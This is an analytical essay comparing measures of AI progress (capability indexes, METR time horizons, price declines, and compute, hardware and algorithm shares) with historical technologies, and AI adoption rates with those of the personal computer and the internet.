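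The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and time horizons largely describe the same progress in different units, although the index rises roughly linearly while time horizons grow exponentially. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI goes with one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At Epoch AI's recent estimate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about once every 130 days.

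### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. The score has risen by about 15 points a year since then, which implies roughly 8 a year earlier. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a single test of unusual machine-learning problems. The timing also fits a change in the technology. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

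However, the tests changed at about the same time. From 2024 researchers produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models are best. Adding these tests to an index of general capability gives those skills more weight. The newer benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as discriminating on average, so the same gain in capability raises their scores by more. Epoch AI's model estimates each test's discrimination and is meant to correct for this, but the correction works only if the curve it assumes is right for every test. WeirdML is less discriminating and shows no bend, which fits this explanation, although one benchmark is weak evidence.

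Something similar may have happened with time horizons. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered the short set. A long task has many steps, and failing any one of them can ruin it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power 20). If it improves to 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 36 per cent of the time. Steady improvement in single steps can therefore look like a sudden acceleration once the test moves to longer tasks. That acceleration is real for someone who wants long tasks done, but it does not necessarily mean that the underlying skill began to improve faster.

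Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results with a more flexible curve and found another irregularity. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through this easier range in 2024. METR gives a horizon of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, from May of that year, and Lee gives about 40 minutes for o1, from December.

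The easy stretch cannot explain the growth that followed it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the time horizon rose from 1 hour to 12, doubling every 97 days. Even if the 12-hour estimate were twice the true value, the doubling time would be 134 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of 135 days for the first part of 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record. METR also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, who works there, that these results depend on long tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimates, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

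There is good evidence of fast progress on software tasks that take people an hour or more. The claim that progress was slower before 2024 is much less certain, because METR could test the earlier models only on tasks that take people seconds or minutes.

### Signs of a second acceleration

METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's internal data raised the possibility that progress had sped up again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

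Outsiders cannot check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The case rests partly on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

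Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can speed up without the best models improving faster. As a partial check, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. That is about 17 per cent faster, far less than the near-doubling at Anthropic, and some of the difference may come from the choice of benchmarks.

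## How much of AI's progress is falling cost, and how much is rising spending?

A model can score higher on a test because its developers found better methods or because it uses more computing power. Benchmark scores and time horizons don't separate the two. For steam engines, coal burned per horsepower-hour separated better design from greater fuel use, because it measured the fuel needed for a fixed amount of work. The closest counterpart for AI is the price of a fixed capability, which is the lowest price at a given date for a model that reaches a given score.

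Price is a less precise measure than pounds of coal. It includes the seller's profit, so new competitors can drive it down, and a company may sell below cost to win customers.

### The price of GPT-3.5's performance

Companies sell access to their models by the token, which is a piece of a word, and usually quote prices per million tokens. Epoch AI tracked how cheaply a customer could match the scores of older models on six benchmarks. One of those older models was GPT-3.5, which got 64.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These models successively lowered the price of doing at least as well:

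| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell 286-fold in 673 days, or about 21-fold a year, halving every 82 days. (Counting the period as 23 whole months gives 19-fold a year.) The last model in the table scored 75 per cent, so customers also got a better product.

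The rate depends heavily on the first step, a tenfold cut within about three months. Measured from March 2023 instead, the price fell about 8-fold a year. A series like this begins when few companies can supply a new capability, so part of the fall probably comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical gains.

Even an 8-fold yearly fall in the price of a given level of AI performance is far faster than the fall in steam's cost per horsepower, which halved about every 49 years. But a horsepower was as useful to a mill in 1910 as in 1800, whereas many people who paid for GPT-3.5 in 2022 wanted something better by 2024. We can therefore learn little about what they were spending from the price of GPT-3.5-level performance.

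### Why the estimates disagree

Epoch AI fitted 21 trends of this kind, each for one older model's score on one benchmark. The price declines range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of about 50-fold. All the trends above 100-fold a year cover about thirteen months or less, while those covering at least eighteen months range from 9-fold to about 80-fold. The steepest is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The price of matching that score fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. That is a 62-fold fall in seven months, so the yearly rate assumes the fall would have continued at the same pace. Epoch AI was less sure that the fastest declines would last.

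Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got lower figures by pricing a complete run of a benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens at the time. They then fitted this equation to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price:

ln *P* = *a* + *b* ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *ct*

Here *P* is the price of the run, *s* is the score and *t* is the date in years. The number *c* gives the yearly change in price for a constant score, and when it is negative the price falls by a factor of e^(−*c*) a year. For April 2024 to November 2025, they found falls of 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on a test of fixing software, which they summarise as roughly 5- to 10-fold. The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90 per cent confidence interval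 includes no fall.

They attribute the gap with Epoch AI partly to studying a later period, which leaves out the first big price cuts, and partly to having many more models per benchmark. They also counted tokens, and recent models often use more of them. The price of a run fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. His index covers the list prices of several hundred models, not just the cheapest at each level. He first calculated a conventional price index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, and found a fall of only 7 per cent a year. This method misses most of the improvement because new models usually launch at about the same price as the models they surpass. Nordhaus found the same flaw in price indexes for light.

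Zhu then adjusted prices for capability, which he estimated from scores on 64 benchmarks. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Half of the total change came in two months of 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. The adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

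The size of the decline depends on how he measured capability. Six of the benchmarks that link old models to new ones showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Leaving these out hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them and reduced the estimated decline to between 29 and 32 per cent a year. An index of capability can therefore rank models reliably but still measure the differences between them poorly.

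| What the estimate covers | Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 2021–25 | 50-fold (median) | 2 months |
| A full benchmark run at a fixed score | 2024–25 | 5- to 10-fold | 4–5 months |
| Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | 2025–26 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Zhu's rate is close to the one Nordhaus found for computing after 1945, when the cost of a calculation halved roughly every year and a half. The faster estimates measure what a customer can save by always switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. That saving is real, but Zhu's data suggest that it too had slowed. The lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the middle of the January 2025 range, and 2.3-fold among those in the top quarter.

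### Price per token and price per task

Someone who uses a model to get a job done pays for the whole job:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

The price per token can overstate or understate how much the cost of a task has fallen, because the number of tokens needed also changes. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath. In December GPT-5.2, set to reason only briefly, matched that score with about 5 million. The total cost fell roughly threefold while the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

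Reasoning models raise the cost of getting the best available result, because on many tasks they do better the more tokens they use. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI explains that running a model at its best has become more expensive, while any given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even as token prices fall. In their hypothetical example, tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on the first version of ARC-AGI.

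Changes in the price of a typical completed task are harder to measure. Zhu tried, but could not tell from his data whether the price had risen or fallen. He had withdrawn a firmer result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. The main problem was that his source had counted each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

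Epoch AI is more confident. Its September 2026 article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye, headlined "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", puts the fall at 13-fold a year. Zhu describes related work by Roodman and Luke Emberson that finds the same rate since 2023 by tracking the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across all models and reasoning settings. Zhu could not test this result because his data include only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest costs. A 13-fold yearly fall means that the cost halves about every three months, compared with every 11 months for computing in its fastest decade. The headline is therefore probably right about the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance, but Zhu's figures do not show that the average price of AI has fallen faster than the price of computing once did.

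### How much higher scores owe to higher running costs

Gundlach and colleagues also compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose at a fixed cost per run. Holding cost constant cut the rate of progress by about half on the science questions, but by only 15 per cent in mathematics and 19 per cent in software. The researchers suggest that newer training methods had improved mathematics and software skills without making the models more expensive to run. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records on the science questions, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of time, since record-setting models were also getting more expensive.

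Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a similar check on time horizons by counting only results below various cost limits. Time horizons still doubled around every three months under the strictest limit, so the increase did not come just from spending more on each task. Redwood acknowledges that, among tasks of a given length, models may succeed mostly on those that are cheap for them. The measured costs would then understate the cost of ordinary work.

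These results suggest that higher running costs explain little of the recent progress in software, where the growth in time horizons is best documented. The results don't include what developers spend before a model goes on sale.

### More computing power, cheaper chips and better methods

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers can increase compute by spending more or by getting more computation for each dollar.

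Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals cover serving customers as well as training models.

Chips have improved more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that computing performance per dollar rises by around 30 per cent a year, doubling in about 2.6 years. The computers Nordhaus studied improved at least twice as fast in the decades around 2000. Counting arithmetic alone may understate the recent gains, because running AI agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to an Epoch AI index that includes these factors, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

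Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods, such as improved training data or model designs, reach the same performance with less computation. To measure this for training, researchers compare how much computation models from different dates needed to reach a set level of performance. Epoch AI found that the amount needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year.

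Gundlach and colleagues used prices to estimate how much better algorithms have cut the cost of running a model. They included only open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, because competition should keep the price of these close to the cost of running them. The price of a benchmark run on such models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to algorithms. They treated the hardware gain as a 30 per cent fall in cost, but 30 per cent more performance per dollar is only a 23 per cent fall. With that correction, the result would be closer to 3.5-fold.

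*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares these two estimates with a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures look close, but they don't all measure the same thing. Training a small model for longer uses more compute in training but less when the model is run. Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation. This makes an existing capability cheap to reproduce, but only after someone has paid for the large model. Estimates based on matching old scores can therefore be much higher than the efficiency gain for a model that achieves new capabilities.

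The price-based estimate is also uncertain. Its 90 per cent intervals run from 1.5- to 6.8-fold for science and from 1.4- to 7.9-fold for mathematics. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, instead of only those that improved on earlier ones in score or price, the central figures dropped to 1.9-fold for mathematics and 0.85-fold for science. The science figure is less than a third of the original estimate and means that efficiency got slightly worse. They think developers of the added models had different goals, such as speed.

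A rough calculation shows how the three sources of progress compare. If training compute grows fivefold a year and hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3, extra spending must account for the remaining 3.8. A threefold gain in algorithms brings the total to 15-fold. Because these factors multiply, their shares come from their logarithms:

| Source | Yearly factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
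| More spending | 3.8 | 50% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 41% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.3 | 10% |

If algorithms improved 1.4-fold a year, spending would account for 69 per cent of the growth, and if they improved 7.9-fold, it would account for 37 per cent. Even this range assumes that efficiency in training improves about as fast as efficiency in use. The sources of growth also depend on one another, because researchers need a lot of computing power to find better algorithms. Still, spending seems to account for at least a third of the growth, and perhaps well over half.

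### AI investment and the railways

Railway building is a natural comparison for spending on this scale. Crafts puts the value of Britain's railways in 1855 at 30 per cent of a year's GDP, but that value had built up over 25 years. Fortune (2026) puts annual spending on AI computing at roughly 2 per cent of GDP, apparently American GDP. Comparing the two figures directly would make AI investment look far smaller than it is.

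Crafts gives no yearly figures for railway investment, but we can estimate it roughly from his other figures. If the British economy grew by 2.4 per cent a year, as he finds for 1831–73, building that railway stock over 25 years took about 1.6 per cent of GDP a year on average. AI investment is already a little above this.

Railway building was very uneven, though, and was fastest before 1850. If railway capital per worker had grown steadily until then, at its average rate of 22.8 per cent a year, investment in the final year would have been 4 to 5 per cent of GDP, more than twice the figure for AI. Growth was probably not steady, so the actual peak could have been higher still.

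AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete sooner than embankments and tunnels. If it lasts five years on average, investing 2 per cent of GDP a year can never build a stock worth more than about 10 per cent of GDP. Keeping a stock as large as the railways' would take about 6 per cent of GDP a year, much of it to replace old machines.

The growth of AI spending is harder to sustain than its present level. If total investment tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending on computing has, it would rise from 2 to 18 per cent of GDP in two years. That is about four times the estimated share of GDP that Britain invested in railways around 1850. Rising spending will therefore probably contribute less to AI's progress within a few years, unless AI raises output enough to pay for the increase.

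## Is AI spreading faster than the personal computer and the internet did?

About 62 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The internet took about seven years to reach a similar share of Americans after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer took roughly 18 years after IBM launched its PC. By this measure, AI has spread faster. Its lead shrinks or disappears if one measures from a different date, or counts paying customers or hours of use instead of users.

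### The same question, forty years apart

The best-known comparison is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024). In October 1984 the American government began asking people in its monthly labour survey whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home. The economists copied this wording in an online survey about generative AI. They explained what generative AI is, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They also asked about use outside work.

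More than 10,000 members of a commercial panel answered the survey in August and November 2024. Members sign up for online surveys, so they might have been keener on technology than most people. The economists weighted the answers to match the population and checked them against other surveys. A different online panel gave a share of users of 40.7 per cent, close to the economists' 39.6. The Pew Research Center draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. It found in February 2024 that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 per cent in the economists' survey later that year. The panel therefore does not seem badly skewed.

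The researchers counted the years since each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial opening of the internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

| Technology | Years since launch | All use | Use at work | Use outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2024 | 2 | 40% | 27% | 34% |
| Personal computer, 1984 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
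| Internet, 1997 | 2 | 20% | | |

The figures for work are shares of employed people. AI had spread about as fast as the PC at work, and its overall lead came from use outside work. The 1984 question covered any computer, so a clerk using a mainframe terminal would have answered yes. Some of the 25 per cent were using a technology much older than the IBM PC, so the figure overstates how fast the PC spread.

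In October 2025 Bick and colleagues raised their estimate of the share of adults using AI in late 2024 from nearly 40 per cent to 45 per cent. A quarter of respondents to the original survey had never heard of generative AI and skipped the questions about using it, so a change in how the economists handled this group may explain the difference. The 2025 versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* say AI spread at work as fast as the PC did, while the version published in *Management Science* in 2026 says it spread faster.

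### Growth since 2024

The economists repeat the survey every quarter. Two series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, give the results:

| Quarter | All adults aged 18–64 | Employed adults, for work |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
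| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

The last row shows the May 2026 result, which was still the newest when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* on 18 November.

Growth in overall use has slowed. Use went from almost nothing to 45 per cent in the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, then rose by another 17 points in the next 21 months. Use at work rose by about 2 points between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, then by 10 points over the following year. Use at work is now 45 per cent after three and a half years, well ahead of the PC's 25 per cent after three years.

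If overall use of AI is following a logistic curve towards 100 per cent, the rise since 2024 implies a growth rate *k* of about 0.4 a year, which would take use from 10 to 90 per cent in about 11 years. Growth in home internet access between 1997 and 2000 implied the same 11 years, but the rise from 10 to 90 per cent actually took 26. AI's present pace therefore does not guarantee that it will complete that rise faster than the internet did.

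Estimates of AI use and its growth differ between surveys. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports an Edison Research survey in which weekly use of AI chatbots rose from 52 per cent of adults in February 2026 to 65 per cent in May. Bick and colleagues' series rose by only 4 points over the same months, and its May figure for any use was lower than Edison's for weekly use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one recent survey found a decline in use at work, while Gallup found growth, as did Bick and colleagues.

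### ChatGPT's weekly users

Company user counts come from computer records, so they do not depend on what people remember or consider to be AI. ChatGPT had about 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The count doubled in under seven months during 2024, but growth slowed to about one doubling a year over the ten months to February 2026.

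The internet had at most about 500 million users around 2001, six years after it opened to commercial use. ChatGPT passed that number in under two and a half years, but billions of people were already online and could use it without buying or installing anything. This also contributed a lot to ChatGPT's well-known record of reaching 100 million users in two months. Epoch AI names two possible exceptions to that record, the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads, and Threads was built on people's existing Instagram accounts.

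The weekly count shows that a great many people return to ChatGPT, but someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who works with it all day. The count may include a person with two accounts twice, and it leaves out people who use only a rival product. It also doesn't separate work from homework or entertainment.

### Why the Census Bureau finds so few firms using AI

In November 2025, 41 per cent of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs, but the Census Bureau found that only about 18 per cent of firms used AI. Most of this gap comes from how the Bureau counts. Until that autumn its figure had been 10 per cent or less, which some researchers took as evidence that businesses were slow to adopt AI.

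The wording of the question made a large difference. From 2023 the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", which left out a shop that used it to write advertisements. In November 2025 the Bureau changed this to "in any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a St. Louis Fed paper by Bick and four co-authors, reports that the measured rate rose from about 10 per cent to 17 almost at once. The new wording may still miss some use. European statisticians show firms a list of eight specific technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. If broad and narrow use were related in the United States as they are in Europe, the US rate would have been 34 per cent in early 2025.

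The Bureau's headline rate also gives a corner shop the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees. In a town with nine two-person shops and one factory of 100 people, if only the factory uses AI, 10 per cent of firms use it but 85 per cent of workers are employed by a firm that does. The national figures are nearly as lopsided. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 per cent of all firms and employ 56 per cent of workers, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), gives rates weighted by employment, which close most of the gap:

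| What is counted, late 2025 to January 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, weighted by employment | 41% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |

The last two rows match partly by luck. If one person at a large firm uses AI, the fourth row counts all the firm's employees, so it should be higher than the share of workers who use AI themselves. But some workers may be using AI without their managers' knowledge, which would lower the fourth row. Allen also cites a survey of executives which estimates that 78 per cent of the labour force works at firms using AI. He treats this as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools, and suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to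 report using them.

Adoption estimates also depend on which businesses are sampled. More than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but the data come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider. Epoch AI adjusted an earlier version of these data to account for Ramp's many customers in technology and finance, but still suspected that Ramp's customers in general were early adopters.

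The Bureau's rate has kept rising under the new wording, from 17.3 per cent of firms in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it had reached 40.7 per cent in the October data, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. A chart that joins the old and new series without marking the break would show a false surge in late 2025.

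### Where the clock starts

Bick and colleagues' launch dates are reasonable for measuring how quickly people take up a product once they can easily get it. But each date follows a long period of development, and other dates are possible. OpenAI offered GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to software developers in 2020. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, came out in 1977, four years before the IBM PC.

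The next table shows how long each technology took, measured from several starting points, to reach 60 per cent of Americans. AI passed that mark in spring 2026 and the internet in about 2002. The PC passed it around the start of 2000, according to a straight-line estimate between its 20 per cent share in 1984 and its 70 per cent share in 2003.

| Technology | Starting point | Years to 60% |
|---|---|---|
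| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3½ |
| AI | GPT-3, 2020 | 6 |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | 13½ |
| AI | First research, 1950s | about 70 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 7 |
| Internet | ARPANET, 1969 | 33 |
| Computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 18 |
| Computer | Apple II and rivals, 1977 | 23 |
| Computer | First electronic computers, 1940s | about 55 |

Measured from GPT-3, AI has spread barely faster than the internet did. Measured from AlexNet, it has spread more slowly than the internet did from 1995, but still faster than the PC. If all three are measured from the first research or the first machines, AI drops from first place to last, and the internet ranks first.

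Some of these pairings are unfair. AlexNet was a research program, so it is fairer to compare it with the ARPANET, and on that comparison AI spread much faster. Epoch AI considered the same objection and argued that language models from before about 2020 were too poor to count as the same technology. It found that starting the count at GPT-3 would add only about two years to the time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users.

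The start date also depends on how AI is defined. Spam filters and web searches relied on machine learning long before ChatGPT, but most of their users would not have told a survey-taker that they used AI. If such uses are counted, AI spread earlier and much more widely than any of these surveys suggest.

Comparing how fast each technology spread once it was well established avoids having to choose a start date. AI use has grown by about 10 percentage points a year since August 2024. Internet use grew by about 8 points a year as it rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and computer use grew by under 3 points a year as it rose from 20 to 70 per cent. On this measure, AI is spreading much faster than the computer did, but only a little faster than the internet did.

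### Buying a computer and trying a free website

Bick and colleagues suggest that lower cost helps explain AI's lead outside work. A family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, and to get online in 1997 it also needed a modem and a subscription. In 2022 about 97 per cent of working-age Americans already lived in a home with internet access, and ChatGPT was free. The paper's figures for 1984 and 2024 support this explanation. At work, where the employer usually pays, AI had spread about as far as the PC had, but outside work, where people had to buy their own computers, AI was nearly seven times as common.

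AI's spread looks much slower if we count only people who pay for it. ChatGPT had about 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026, a little over three years after its release. Even if half of them were Americans and no two lived together, they would live in only about a fifth of American homes. Home internet access, which usually required a monthly fee, had reached 18 per cent of homes after two and a half years. This comparison leaves out subscriptions to other AI products and subscriptions bought by employers, but it suggests that paid AI use at home has spread no faster than the internet did, and quite possibly more slowly.

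Most people who say they use AI use it regularly. In late 2024, more than 80 per cent of users in Bick and colleagues' survey had used it in the previous week. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now estimates that nearly 90 per cent of users use AI every week, though only about a quarter use it every day.

### How much people use it

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparisons like Bick and colleagues' ignore the price of a PC and the hours people spent using one. They write that generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC, depending on how one measures adoption.

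In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) estimated that American workers spent between 2.0 and 8.1 per cent of all working hours using generative AI. They asked workers in 2025 on how many days they had used AI in the past week, and whether they had used it for less than 15 minutes a day, up to an hour, up to four hours or longer. The range is wide because these time bands are broad.

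The 1984 survey did not record hours, but a quarter of workers used a computer, so to match this they would have needed to spend 8 to 32 per cent of their time on it, or about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of an eight-hour day. Many of them were secretaries and other office staff, who may well have spent longer than that at a keyboard. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about hours of use at work, even though the number of people using AI at work has grown faster.

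The usual reply is that people are also using AI more intensively. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens OpenAI's systems handled per user rose up to 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024. Some of that increase could come from longer answers, and a few heavy users, such as programmers, can raise the average a great deal. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) also found that the share of Americans using AI daily at work rose from 15 to 22 per cent between April and August 2025.

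The clearest evidence is that total AI use is growing, mostly because more people are using it. Evidence that the average user is using it much more is weaker, at least up to the end of 2025. Allen reports that 12 per cent of workers in Bick and colleagues' survey used AI every workday in November 2025, up from about 9 per cent a year earlier. But the number of workers using AI at all grew at almost the same rate, so daily users made up about 29 per cent of AI users in both years.

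Managers do not seem to be heavy users either. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average.

### Widespread but shallow

A worker may use AI for only part of a job. To measure this, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked each worker for an exact occupation, then showed the ten tasks that a government database ranks as most important for it. The workers marked the tasks they performed and those for which they regularly used AI.

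Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary by the same economists, gives the share of occupations and tasks above three levels of use:

| Share of workers using AI | Occupations above this level | Tasks above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | more than 80% | more than 40% |
| 50% | 40% | under 3% |
| 70% | 16% | none |

The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow". In computer and information research, the occupation with the highest use, 87 per cent of workers used AI, and even among animal caretakers 5 per cent did. But the most common use was reading documents to gather technical information, and only 61 per cent of the people who did that task used AI for it. In jobs where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different tasks.

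Firms show the same pattern. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about.

Use may deepen with experience. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suited AI were also more likely to use it outside work. Bick and colleagues think people make an effort to learn the technology for one purpose and then find others. Part of the difference could arise because the people with the most uses for AI started earlier. Workers with similar tasks still differed a good deal, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a survey cannot settle the question completely.

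### AI in the longer record

Most technologies have spread faster than those before them, so AI's lead over the PC is partly expected. Epoch AI fitted a trend to American household technologies and found that the time to reach 70 per cent of homes fell from about 40 years for those introduced around 1900 to about 17 for those introduced in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about 12 years to reach 50 per cent, whereas generative AI took two and a half. But most of the earlier technologies were appliances that people had to buy, and Epoch AI included only those that eventually reached 70 per cent.

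In the widest historical comparison, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Records of first use are often missing, so they inferred the arrival date from how use grew afterwards. In their model, use of a new technology grows very quickly at first and then slows towards the growth rate of the wider economy, so a country where use is still growing unusually fast must have adopted the technology recently. The average lag was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

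By this measure AI has arrived exceptionally quickly, because people in most countries had access to ChatGPT soon after its release. But the lag measures only when a technology arrives, and a country can adopt one early and still use very little of it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged over the past two centuries, while the gap in how intensively those countries used the technologies had widened.

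## Can progress measured in different units be put on one scale?

After 1812, the average duty of Cornish pumping engines, meaning the work they did per bushel of coal, took about 19.5 years, or 7,100 days, to double. METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model completes half the time, has doubled every 196 days since 2019, or every 89 days counting only models released since 2024. By this measure, AI would have improved 36 or 80 times as fast as the steam engine, depending on which doubling time is used.

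The division is correct, but steam alone offers several other figures to start from:

| Measure of steam | Period | Doubling time | AI's relative speed (196 days) | AI's relative speed (89 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed horsepower, Britain | 1760–1907 | 13 years | 25 | 55 |
| Best duty, Cornwall | 1813–38 | 15 years | 28 | 61 |
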